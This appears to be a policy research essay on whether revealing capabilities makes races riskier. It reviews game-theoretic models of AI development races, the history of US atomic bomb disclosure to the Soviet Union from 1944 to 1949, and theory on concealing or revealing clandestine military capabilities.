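### Capability, safety and enmity

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder and 1 − η to every other team, where η is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

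The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. At μ = 2, the strongest possible team would still beat the weakest even if it took every precaution and the weakest took none.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. When two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(1 + η), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

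If both teams know both capabilities, only the lead Δ matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard therefore gives up if the leader's safety is at most Δ/η, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/η exceeds 1.

Two pairs of teams show how disclosure can work in either direction. As an illustration, take an enmity of 0.5:

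| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 (strong and nearly level) | 0% | 80% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 (weak and far apart) | 60% | 0% |

The strong teams are careful until they learn that the race is close. In the weak pair, the team at 0.6 takes risks because it fears its rival is stronger, and it becomes more careful when it learns that the rival is far behind.

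Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. Averaging over all possible pairs, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks, again as an illustration:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| η = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| η = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

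At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information when μ is below 5/3 and riskier above that. This is because a dangerous race under private information requires both teams to be weak, which has a probability that falls as 1/μ², while under public information it only requires them to be close in capability, which has a probability that falls as 1/μ. At maximum enmity, public information is never safer.

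In this model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If so, a government that tests its own system makes the race more dangerous even when it keeps the results secret. But the model leaves out the benefit of finding unsuspected faults through testing, because it assumes that teams always know exactly how safe their systems are.

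### When a small lead isn't decisive

In that race, the competitor with the highest performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. But a state that leads by *g* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)).

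The parameter *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand. With infinite decisiveness, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

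The states choose their safety levels under three information settings. In the formulas below, *F*(*c*) is the chance that a state's capability, adjusted for luck, falls below *c*. Safety can't exceed 1.

| Setting | What each state knows | Safety it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Neither capability | μ / (2η[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)]), the same for both |
| Private | Its own capability | The integral of *F*(*c*)^η up to *x*, divided by *F*(*x*)^η, which rises with capability |
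| Public | Both capabilities | Depends on the gap between them, with no general formula |

The public setting has no general formula, but the payoffs imply that two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(η*m*), capped at 1. They are less careful when the race is more decisive. The following illustration uses an enmity of 0.9 and compares two equally capable states with two whose capabilities differ by 1. In both pairs, each state knows the other's capability.

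| Decisiveness *m* | Risk of disaster between level states | Risk when one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

If luck largely determines who wins, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so even evenly matched rivals stay careful. But if cutting corners can decide the race, learning that they are evenly matched is disastrous for both states, because each then has a strong incentive to take risks to get ahead.

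Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the unknown setting is never riskier than the private one, and that in both settings the risk rises with decisiveness, unless it is zero. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on *m*. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above.

As decisiveness falls from a high level, states that know each other's positions quickly become more careful, because each can tell that cutting corners no longer gives much advantage. States with only private information adjust more slowly, and a reckless state that is behind now sometimes wins by luck.

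The figure of 6 applies only to that enmity and that range of capability. With the same enmity and range but infinite decisiveness, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private, so openness adds little or no danger at that extreme. In this example, openness does most harm when decisiveness is high but luck still plays some part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues print a general condition for public information to be riskier when decisiveness is infinite: μ must exceed ((1 + η)³ + η²)/(3η). The cube seems to be an error, because the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the same expression with a square instead, for enmities up to about 0.62. At an enmity of 0.5, the printed condition makes public information riskier above μ = 2.42 instead of 1.67. The error doesn't affect their finding that either setting can be safer.

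Four historical cases illustrate the argument. The space race after Sputnik represents close rivals with public information, and South Africa's hidden nuclear programme represents close rivals with private information. For large gaps between rivals, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the public case and the missile race of the 1950s is the private one. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for it. The supposed Soviet lead in missiles, for example, was imaginary. By 1961 the United States had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The danger there was also a large arms build-up rather than an accident with the technology itself.

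In an extension of the model, the loser's safety matters too, because states may run several risky tests before one of them wins. Each state is then less careful, since it bears the full burden of its precautions while its rival shares the benefit. When no state knows any state's capability, including its own, and enmity is 0.9, giving the winner's and loser's safety equal weight lowers the chosen level of safety by up to 45%. A demonstration staged to impress a rival could be one of these risky tests, so disclosure could itself add to the danger.

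Emery-Xu and colleagues advise openness early in research and greater caution once a race is close to its end. They also suggest sharing technology or paying compensation to give a state that learns it is behind a reason to stop racing. A government would need to know which stage it was in to use this advice, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. Even a state that believes small leads matter little might cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival believes the opposite.

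### When waiting offers no protection

In the models so far, a higher chance of disaster makes a state more careful, all else being equal. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may not restrain a race at all once it is under way. Tan treats deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, as an option, like an investor's option to buy. Waiting normally has value because research in the meantime makes the system safer, but it loses that value if a rival might deploy first.

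Suppose two governments can each deploy an AGI with an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying lowers a government's payoff by 10. A safe AGI adds 20 for the side that deploys first and nothing for the other, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe that lowers both payoffs by 100. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore 20 for each side, whichever deploys. Deploying first yields 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 on average and letting the rival deploy yields −20, so a government deploys even though it expects a loss.

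The expected cost of catastrophe is the same whether a government deploys first or comes second, so it does not affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", governments deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region. If it cost each side 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5.

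The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally risky system if this government doesn't. The comparison therefore omits the outcome in which neither deploys and each gets 0, which is better than −14 or −20. But a government that knows its rival can't deploy for several years is choosing between −14 and 0, so it waits.

Tan predicts this effect under perfect monitoring, which would include watching a rival's computing hardware and having independent experts audit its systems. A leader that sees its rival is far from a working system can put safety first. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring could start a sprint, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

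His equations contain no term for what either side knows, so both predictions rest on verbal arguments. The first follows easily from the payoffs, but the sprint also requires assuming that the laggard has something it can deploy, even if it is unsafe.

Tan therefore wants governments to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the gains. In the example where the loss from a catastrophe is 100, if the second side received 40% of the value of a safe AGI, neither side would rush to deploy until the AGI was worth 62.5. Deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two sides together at that value.

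### When both sides already agree on the stakes

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Both have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, so the model leaves out private information about capability.

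The country that builds AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the loss *c*.

If *G* exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so knowing the rival's choice would not change its own. If *c* exceeds *G*, each country does best by matching the other's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

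These payoffs determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, so that *G* is 16. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 20, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If *c* is 40, it needs to be only 40% sure. Evidence about a rival's conduct can therefore preserve restraint when both sides see the danger as great, but a slight doubt can end it when the danger only just outweighs the gain.

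When the game repeats until someone builds AGI, each country can threaten to accelerate in future rounds if the other accelerates now. The threat works only if a country can detect that its rival has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues regard verification as necessary for lasting cooperation. They leave private information and differing perceptions of the risk to future work.

The RAND game and Tan's model agree that a country does better to race if its rival is certain to race. In the RAND game, a country facing an accelerating rival incurs *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels and accelerating is better by *G*. The models disagree about whether mutual restraint is still possible, which the RAND game allows if the danger is large enough. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND game describes countries deciding whether to race and his model describes countries already racing.

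Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China through a sequence of games. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation may emerge only when the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse or the spread of AGI to others.

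The factors RAND lists for these games don't include what each country knows about the other's capability. If sabotage is a dominant strategy in the strict sense, a country would choose it whatever it learned about the other's plans. Disclosure could then help only by changing the payoffs, for instance by convincing both countries that the dangers are larger than they thought.

### Why the models disagree about disclosure

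| Model | Treatment of information | Effect of learning more |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Compares no, private and full knowledge of capability | Ignorance is safest; full knowledge can be safer or riskier than private |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Makes the same comparison, with luck added | Full knowledge is usually riskier than private only in very decisive races |
| Tan | Discusses monitoring in words, outside the equations | Calm while the rival is far from deployment, then a possible sprint |
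| Abraham and colleagues | Gives both sides the same information but hides their choices | Verified restraint helps if the danger outweighs the gain from racing |

The models' results differ partly because the rivals learn different things. In the first two models they learn each other's strength, while in the RAND game they need to learn each other's conduct. A government might be able to show that it tests its systems thoroughly without showing how powerful they are. That would give a rival the reassurance that matters in the RAND game without revealing that the race is close. But testing records could easily reveal capability too, so it may be hard in practice to disclose conduct alone.

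The models also explain little about a government's decision to disclose. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume from the start that either both states see everything or neither sees the other. Real disclosure is more often one-sided. If one government reveals a strong system and its rival stays silent, only the rival knows the size of the gap. The rival may ease off or speed up, and the government that disclosed has to choose its own level of safety without knowing which.

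None of these papers fits its model to data. Researchers have estimated how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, but a government couldn't tell from such an estimate alone whether the race is in the safer or the riskier range. It would also need to know how much a lead of that size improves the chance of winning, how much speed each side could gain by dropping precautions, and how much each fears the other's success.

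## The atomic bomb, 1944 to 1949: disclosure and use before the effects were understood

From 1944 to 1949, American officials repeatedly had to decide what to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb. They made the first decisions before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, and later ones before anyone knew how useful it would be in diplomacy. Many of their memoranda are now public, so we can compare what they expected with what happened.

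The United States was building the bomb with British help in the secret Manhattan Project. Neither government had told their ally against Germany, the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin, about the project, but his spies had. Stalin learned of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, and President Roosevelt was unaware of this, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Zaidi and Dafoe's study of early attempts to govern the bomb, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), dates the American discovery of Soviet atomic espionage to 1943. American leaders were therefore debating whether to reveal a programme that Stalin already knew about.

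### Bohr's proposal and the Hyde Park agreement

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was designed, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr's first serious question there was "Is it really big enough?" Bohr hoped that a sufficiently dangerous weapon would push governments into cooperating. He met British prime minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it.

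Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) included parts of the memoranda he had written for the American government. He argued that any American lead would be temporary because making the explosive material would become easier. He thought countries could prevent a secret arms race only by opening their industry and military preparations to each other, and that none would do so without a guarantee of common security. He also thought governments could judge each other's sincerity only once they began discussing what each would give up.

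Bohr wanted the talks to start before the bomb was finished. He warned in March 1945 that if the Americans waited until rival programmes were well advanced, their offer might look like "an attempt at coercion". He thought the Americans could start the conversation without revealing much, by asking how each government would respond if the known possibilities of atomic physics became real. That would disclose American intentions but not how to build a bomb.

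Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records their agreement to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy". "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. The agreement said they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and it called for enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes".

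Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, had a different view of disclosure but little chance to put it to the president. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) describes a White House meeting three days after the agreement. Roosevelt was worried that Bohr was a security risk. Bush understood Bohr to want immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany and a peace kept by Britain and America, although Bohr's memorandum had called for an agreement that excluded no nation. Bush himself favoured disclosing almost everything once the bomb had been used. He feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he couldn't say so in front of Churchill's adviser, Lord Cherwell.

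The next day, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet. Bush and his colleague James Conant soon advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the science with all countries while keeping manufacturing and military details secret.

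Even the Hyde Park agreement was hard for American officials to consult. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, they had no authenticated copy, according to a State Department note to Churchill in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Stimson had to ask the British for one.

### What officials expected of the bomb

Harry Truman became president knowing almost nothing about the project. Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb. According to the minutes of its meeting on 31 May 1945, Oppenheimer estimated that one of the first bombs would explode with the force of 2,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Before the first test, code-named Trinity, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the result. Their guesses ran from zero to 45,000 tons, and Oppenheimer guessed 300. On 16 July the bomb exploded with a force of about 20,000 tons.

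Some senior officials doubted that the project would produce anything. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Truman that the bomb would never go off and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July, had warned Roosevelt in March that the project's cost was approaching two billion dollars with no assurance of success. General George Marshall instead questioned the bomb's use against cities, and he is the only high-level official on record as doing so before Hiroshima, according to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings*.

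The situation was therefore close to shared ignorance. The Trinity test removed much of the doubt about the plutonium design. Nobody had tested the uranium bomb before an American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima, though its designers were confident in its simpler mechanism.

The human effects were harder to predict. Arthur Compton, a physicist who advised the committee, recalled that Oppenheimer had expected about 20,000 deaths in an attacked city, assuming people would take shelter. Later estimates of deaths in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 range from about 90,000 to 166,000.

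### The argument over a demonstration

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected to using the bomb on Japan without warning. Their report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), called the way America first revealed the bomb a matter of "great, perhaps fateful importance". It warned that a surprise attack could destroy the trust America would need for an international agreement. It proposed setting off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. America could then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

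Franck and his colleagues also argued that America should delay revealing the bomb if an agreement was impossible. An arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and America needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile. Until that demonstration, rivals would have to decide whether to invest "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the bomb worked. The group therefore regarded the fact that a bomb was possible as one of the most valuable secrets.

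Both arguments were against a surprise attack but for opposite kinds of disclosure. The choice between them depended on whether Moscow would agree to controls, which the scientists could not know. They also underestimated the bomb, expecting one equal to 20,000 tons of TNT only in ten years and doubting that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Two months later, the Hiroshima bomb exploded with a force of about 15,000 tons (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). But the scientists were right that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's lead.

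James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The report still reached the committee's Scientific Panel, which consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. They could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", as quoted in a Stanford University chronology.

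Compton and Byrnes later recalled committee members' practical objections to a demonstration, raised over lunch on 31 May. The bomb might fail, which would encourage Japan to fight on. If the Japanese knew where to expect the bomb, they might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the target area. A harmless explosion might not persuade Japan's military leaders, and America would have only a few bombs.

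These objections have some merit, but they concern a demonstration to Japan. Franck and colleagues cared most about how Russia and other countries would see America after the war, and the panel's answer hardly addressed this. The panel did think America should tell its allies before using the bomb, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. On 21 June the Interim Committee recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning. It also advised Truman to tell the Russians, if a suitable occasion arose, that America was working on the weapon and expected to use it against Japan.

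### Potsdam and Hiroshima

The Allied leaders' conference at Potsdam, near Berlin, opened the day after the Trinity test. At the end of a session on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and, according to his memoirs, casually mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". Truman recalled that Stalin showed no special interest and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

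Truman had told Stalin that a powerful weapon existed, but not that it was atomic. Zaidi and Dafoe describe him as dodging the issue. Stalin already knew more from his spies than Truman had told him, though Churchill, who was watching, felt certain that Stalin had no idea what Truman meant. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, discussed the remark that evening and agreed to speed up their own programme. Zhukov wrote this decades later, so his account is weak evidence for their exact words.

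Stalin learned little about the weapon from the hint, but he may have learned something about Truman, who could have proposed joint control but didn't.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two attacks, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Any government could now be sure that an atomic bomb worked, which ended the guesswork that Franck and colleagues had hoped to prolong.

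Compton, Lawrence and their colleagues had seen no alternative to using the bomb, but they did not think it would keep America safe for long. In their *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, they told Stimson that they could not guarantee American supremacy in atomic weapons for the coming decades, or that such supremacy would protect the country.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

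On 12 August, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's huge expense and define what its scientists could safely say in public. He also believed the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

He was wrong. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Zaidi and Dafoe find that it helped the Soviet programme in early 1946. The report confirmed which approaches worked, and its omissions gave clues about which did not.

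The first edition mentioned the unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, in which by-products of the reaction absorbed neutrons and choked it. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the deletion. Redacting a document can therefore reveal what a government considers important if an earlier version is still in circulation.

### Byrnes, Stimson and the attempt to bargain

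Byrnes expected the bomb to strengthen his negotiating position when the Allied foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. The ministers disagreed about the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and about which countries should help write the peace treaties. Byrnes never made an explicit threat. Molotov treated the bomb as a joke, asking Byrnes whether he had one in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that he came from the South, where people carried their artillery in their hip pockets. The meeting broke up in early October without an agreement.

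America had proved the bomb's power, but Molotov had little reason to think it would use the bomb on a wartime ally over a dispute about Romania. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes had accepted a more cooperative approach by December because he had realised that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations.

Stimson had changed his mind earlier and more often. In December 1944 he wanted concessions from Moscow before sharing atomic information. At the time of the Trinity test he thought America should insist on a freer Soviet system first. By September he had given up on such demands. In a memorandum to Truman dated 11 September 1945, he warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet suspicion.

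Stimson proposed that America, with British agreement, approach Moscow directly instead of working through a large international meeting. The Soviet Union would agree not to develop atomic weapons. In return, the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. The Cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, his last day in office, and reached no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his coming retirement made it easier for him to propose something so bold.

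Stimson's plan, unlike Bohr's, required Moscow to consider an offer from a government that had already used the bomb twice. Bohr had feared that an offer made in those circumstances would look like coercion. Truman also had little time for private bargaining, because public pressure led him to commit America to the principle of international control before Byrnes had obtained anything in return.

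### Who would disclose first

The plans of 1945 and 1946 all had to set the order in which the two countries would give up their secrets. Bush proposed in November 1945 that they begin by exchanging basic science, then move gradually to inspecting mines and factories. America would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December, Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

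In March 1946, a group of advisers led in practice by Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, named after the two officials who oversaw it. The advisers thought that inspection alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread across countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. Countries could use "denatured" fuel, which the advisers wrongly believed could not be turned into bombs. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the published plan, acknowledges that America would have to disclose information not generally known. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on transparency than on punishment and so depended on Soviet cooperation.

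Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch told the commission in June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while America kept its bombs until late in the process.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. He said Baruch was asking it to reveal both before America decided whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why America could go on making bombs in the meantime.

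Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal five days after Baruch spoke. It reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be sure that no other country was building a bomb. That December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

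Better drafting would probably not have saved the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any inspection thorough enough to reassure America would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Such an inspection could have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants. America also had a reason to avoid an open exchange, which might have revealed how few bombs it had. Neither government had anything like the binding rules for conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine.

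### How Moscow responded

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, a Soviet decree created a special committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb. It put Lavrentiy Beria, who had long run the secret police, in charge. The Soviet programme had begun earlier, but it now had priority for the country's resources. Stalin chose to copy the American design, which his scientists knew in detail from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos.

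In public, Soviet leaders acted as though the bomb mattered little. Stalin told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. In November 1947 Molotov announced that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. The Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb, but Molotov's statement was accurate in a narrow sense, because Soviet scientists knew how to make one.

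Stalin's calm served a purpose, because looking frightened would have encouraged Byrnes to ask for more. Western observers therefore learned little from his manner about his fear of the bomb or his progress towards building one.

American estimates of Soviet progress toward a bomb varied widely. From November 1945, Groves usually estimated that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he said in December 1945 controlled 97% of output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question his reasoning. Zaidi and Dafoe report that secrecy rules silenced Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought that the Soviet Union could find good uranium and build a bomb fairly quickly. While Groves underestimated Soviet progress, the public overestimated it. By October 1947, about 60% of Americans in one survey believed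 that Russia was already making bombs in quantity.

Secrecy also confused American military planners, who were preparing to use the bomb without knowing how many existed or whether anyone could deliver them. A plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and did not announce it. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet news agency responded ambiguously, saying that the noise might have come from construction blasting and repeating Molotov's claim that the secret of the bomb had been known since 1947. The Soviet government had already let others believe it had the bomb, so it had little to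 gain by announcing its first test.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when the theory of preventive war predicts the most danger. Several American generals and writers called for an attack before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also urged America to threaten war, and one listener remembered him recommending a nuclear attack. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this restraint partly to a public tired of war, a small arsenal and poor knowledge of where Soviet plants were. They add that overconfidence may have helped. Officials who expected their monopoly to last for many years felt no urgency, and reliable news of Soviet progress might have increased the pressure to strike. Soviet secrecy may therefore have protected the country and kept the peace.

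### Was the bomb meant to impress Moscow?

Historians disagree about whether Truman used the bomb partly as a demonstration for Stalin. Turchetti, a historian, traces this thesis to Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy: Hiroshima and Potsdam* (1965). Alperovitz argued that Japan was close to surrender, that American leaders knew there were other ways to end the war, and that they used the bomb largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Europe. He pointed out that Truman had put off the Potsdam conference until the test was due. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him in May 1945 that showing the bomb would make Russia more manageable.

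Critics such as Barton Bernstein accept that officials hoped to impress Moscow, but regard this as a bonus. In their account, Truman wanted to end the war quickly and with fewer American deaths, and he inherited a general assumption that America would use the bomb once it was ready. J. Samuel Walker, reviewing the scholarship in 1990, found that most specialists thought alternatives to the bomb had existed but rejected the claim that the main purpose of using it was political.

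The Hyde Park agreement gives Alperovitz's critics some support, because it shows that Roosevelt and Churchill were considering using the bomb against Japan in September 1944, before the worst quarrels over Eastern Europe. But they wrote only that it "might perhaps" be used, which does not prove that they had already decided. Szilard's testimony is good evidence of what Byrnes hoped, but weaker evidence of why Truman acted. The critics have the better case on the main motive, though Alperovitz was right that officials were thinking about the Soviet Union well before Hiroshima.

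Stalin learned the same thing from Hiroshima whether or not Truman meant the bombing as a signal to him. If Truman meant it to win concessions, it failed in London, and the decree of 20 August suggests that it gave Stalin more reason to hurry the Soviet bomb project.

### Why one case cannot settle the question

Nobody tried the early disclosure Bohr argued for, so we can't tell from the record whether it would have prevented the arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make international control fail. In their view, only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe, might have changed the outcome. They also caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

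Espionage makes the case harder still to interpret. Stalin already knew of the programme from his spies, so a frank conversation in 1944 would mainly have told him that his allies were willing to discuss it. The case therefore offers evidence about disclosing intentions, but little about revealing a capability that a rival hasn't discovered. Without spies, Stalin might have doubted the bomb until Hiroshima and started his own programme later, or the Americans might have trusted him more. When news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, American support for sharing control fell sharply.

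The documents support a set of mechanisms. Secrecy kept Groves's estimate from being challenged, a proven weapon gave Byrnes little leverage, and each side wanted the other to disclose first. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend using the episode to identify mechanisms like these, since it is a single case.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while companies develop most AI. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than an advance in software. Hiroshima gave everyone a visible example of the danger before negotiations began, and AI may not provide one. Additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. They wrote in 2021 that AI was far more public than the bomb had been, but that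 contrast has weakened as companies have begun to hold back their strongest models.

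## Secret weapons, bluffs and selective disclosure since 1945

The atomic bomb lost none of its power when the United States revealed it at Hiroshima. Many later weapons were clandestine capabilities, which exploited a weakness that the enemy could fix once it knew about the weapon. A government could benefit politically from such a weapon only if its rival knew about it, but that knowledge would remove the military benefit. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, argues that a long peacetime competition can make revealing these weapons worthwhile. Most earlier scholars had concluded that governments had little reason to do so.

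### Which secrets a government can afford to reveal

Their theory rests on two questions. Does the owner have another way of doing the same job? And how quickly could the rival repair its weakness? Long worked through the combinations in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from the journal that published the theory:

| | Rival could repair the weakness quickly | Rival would need a long time |
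|---|---|---|
| **Owner has no substitute** | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| **Owner has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give American examples of concealing a capability and of revealing one. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long suggest that the administration may have been willing to do so because it had other sources of intelligence and the Soviet air-defence forces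 were likely to resist an expensive change of codes and procedures.

Long thinks disclosure works best in peacetime, when it can change what a rival builds or whether it competes at all. In a crisis, a rival can back down, repair the weaknesses it has just learned about, and renew the dispute two years later. In a major war, he expects governments to use their secret capabilities rather than disclose them.

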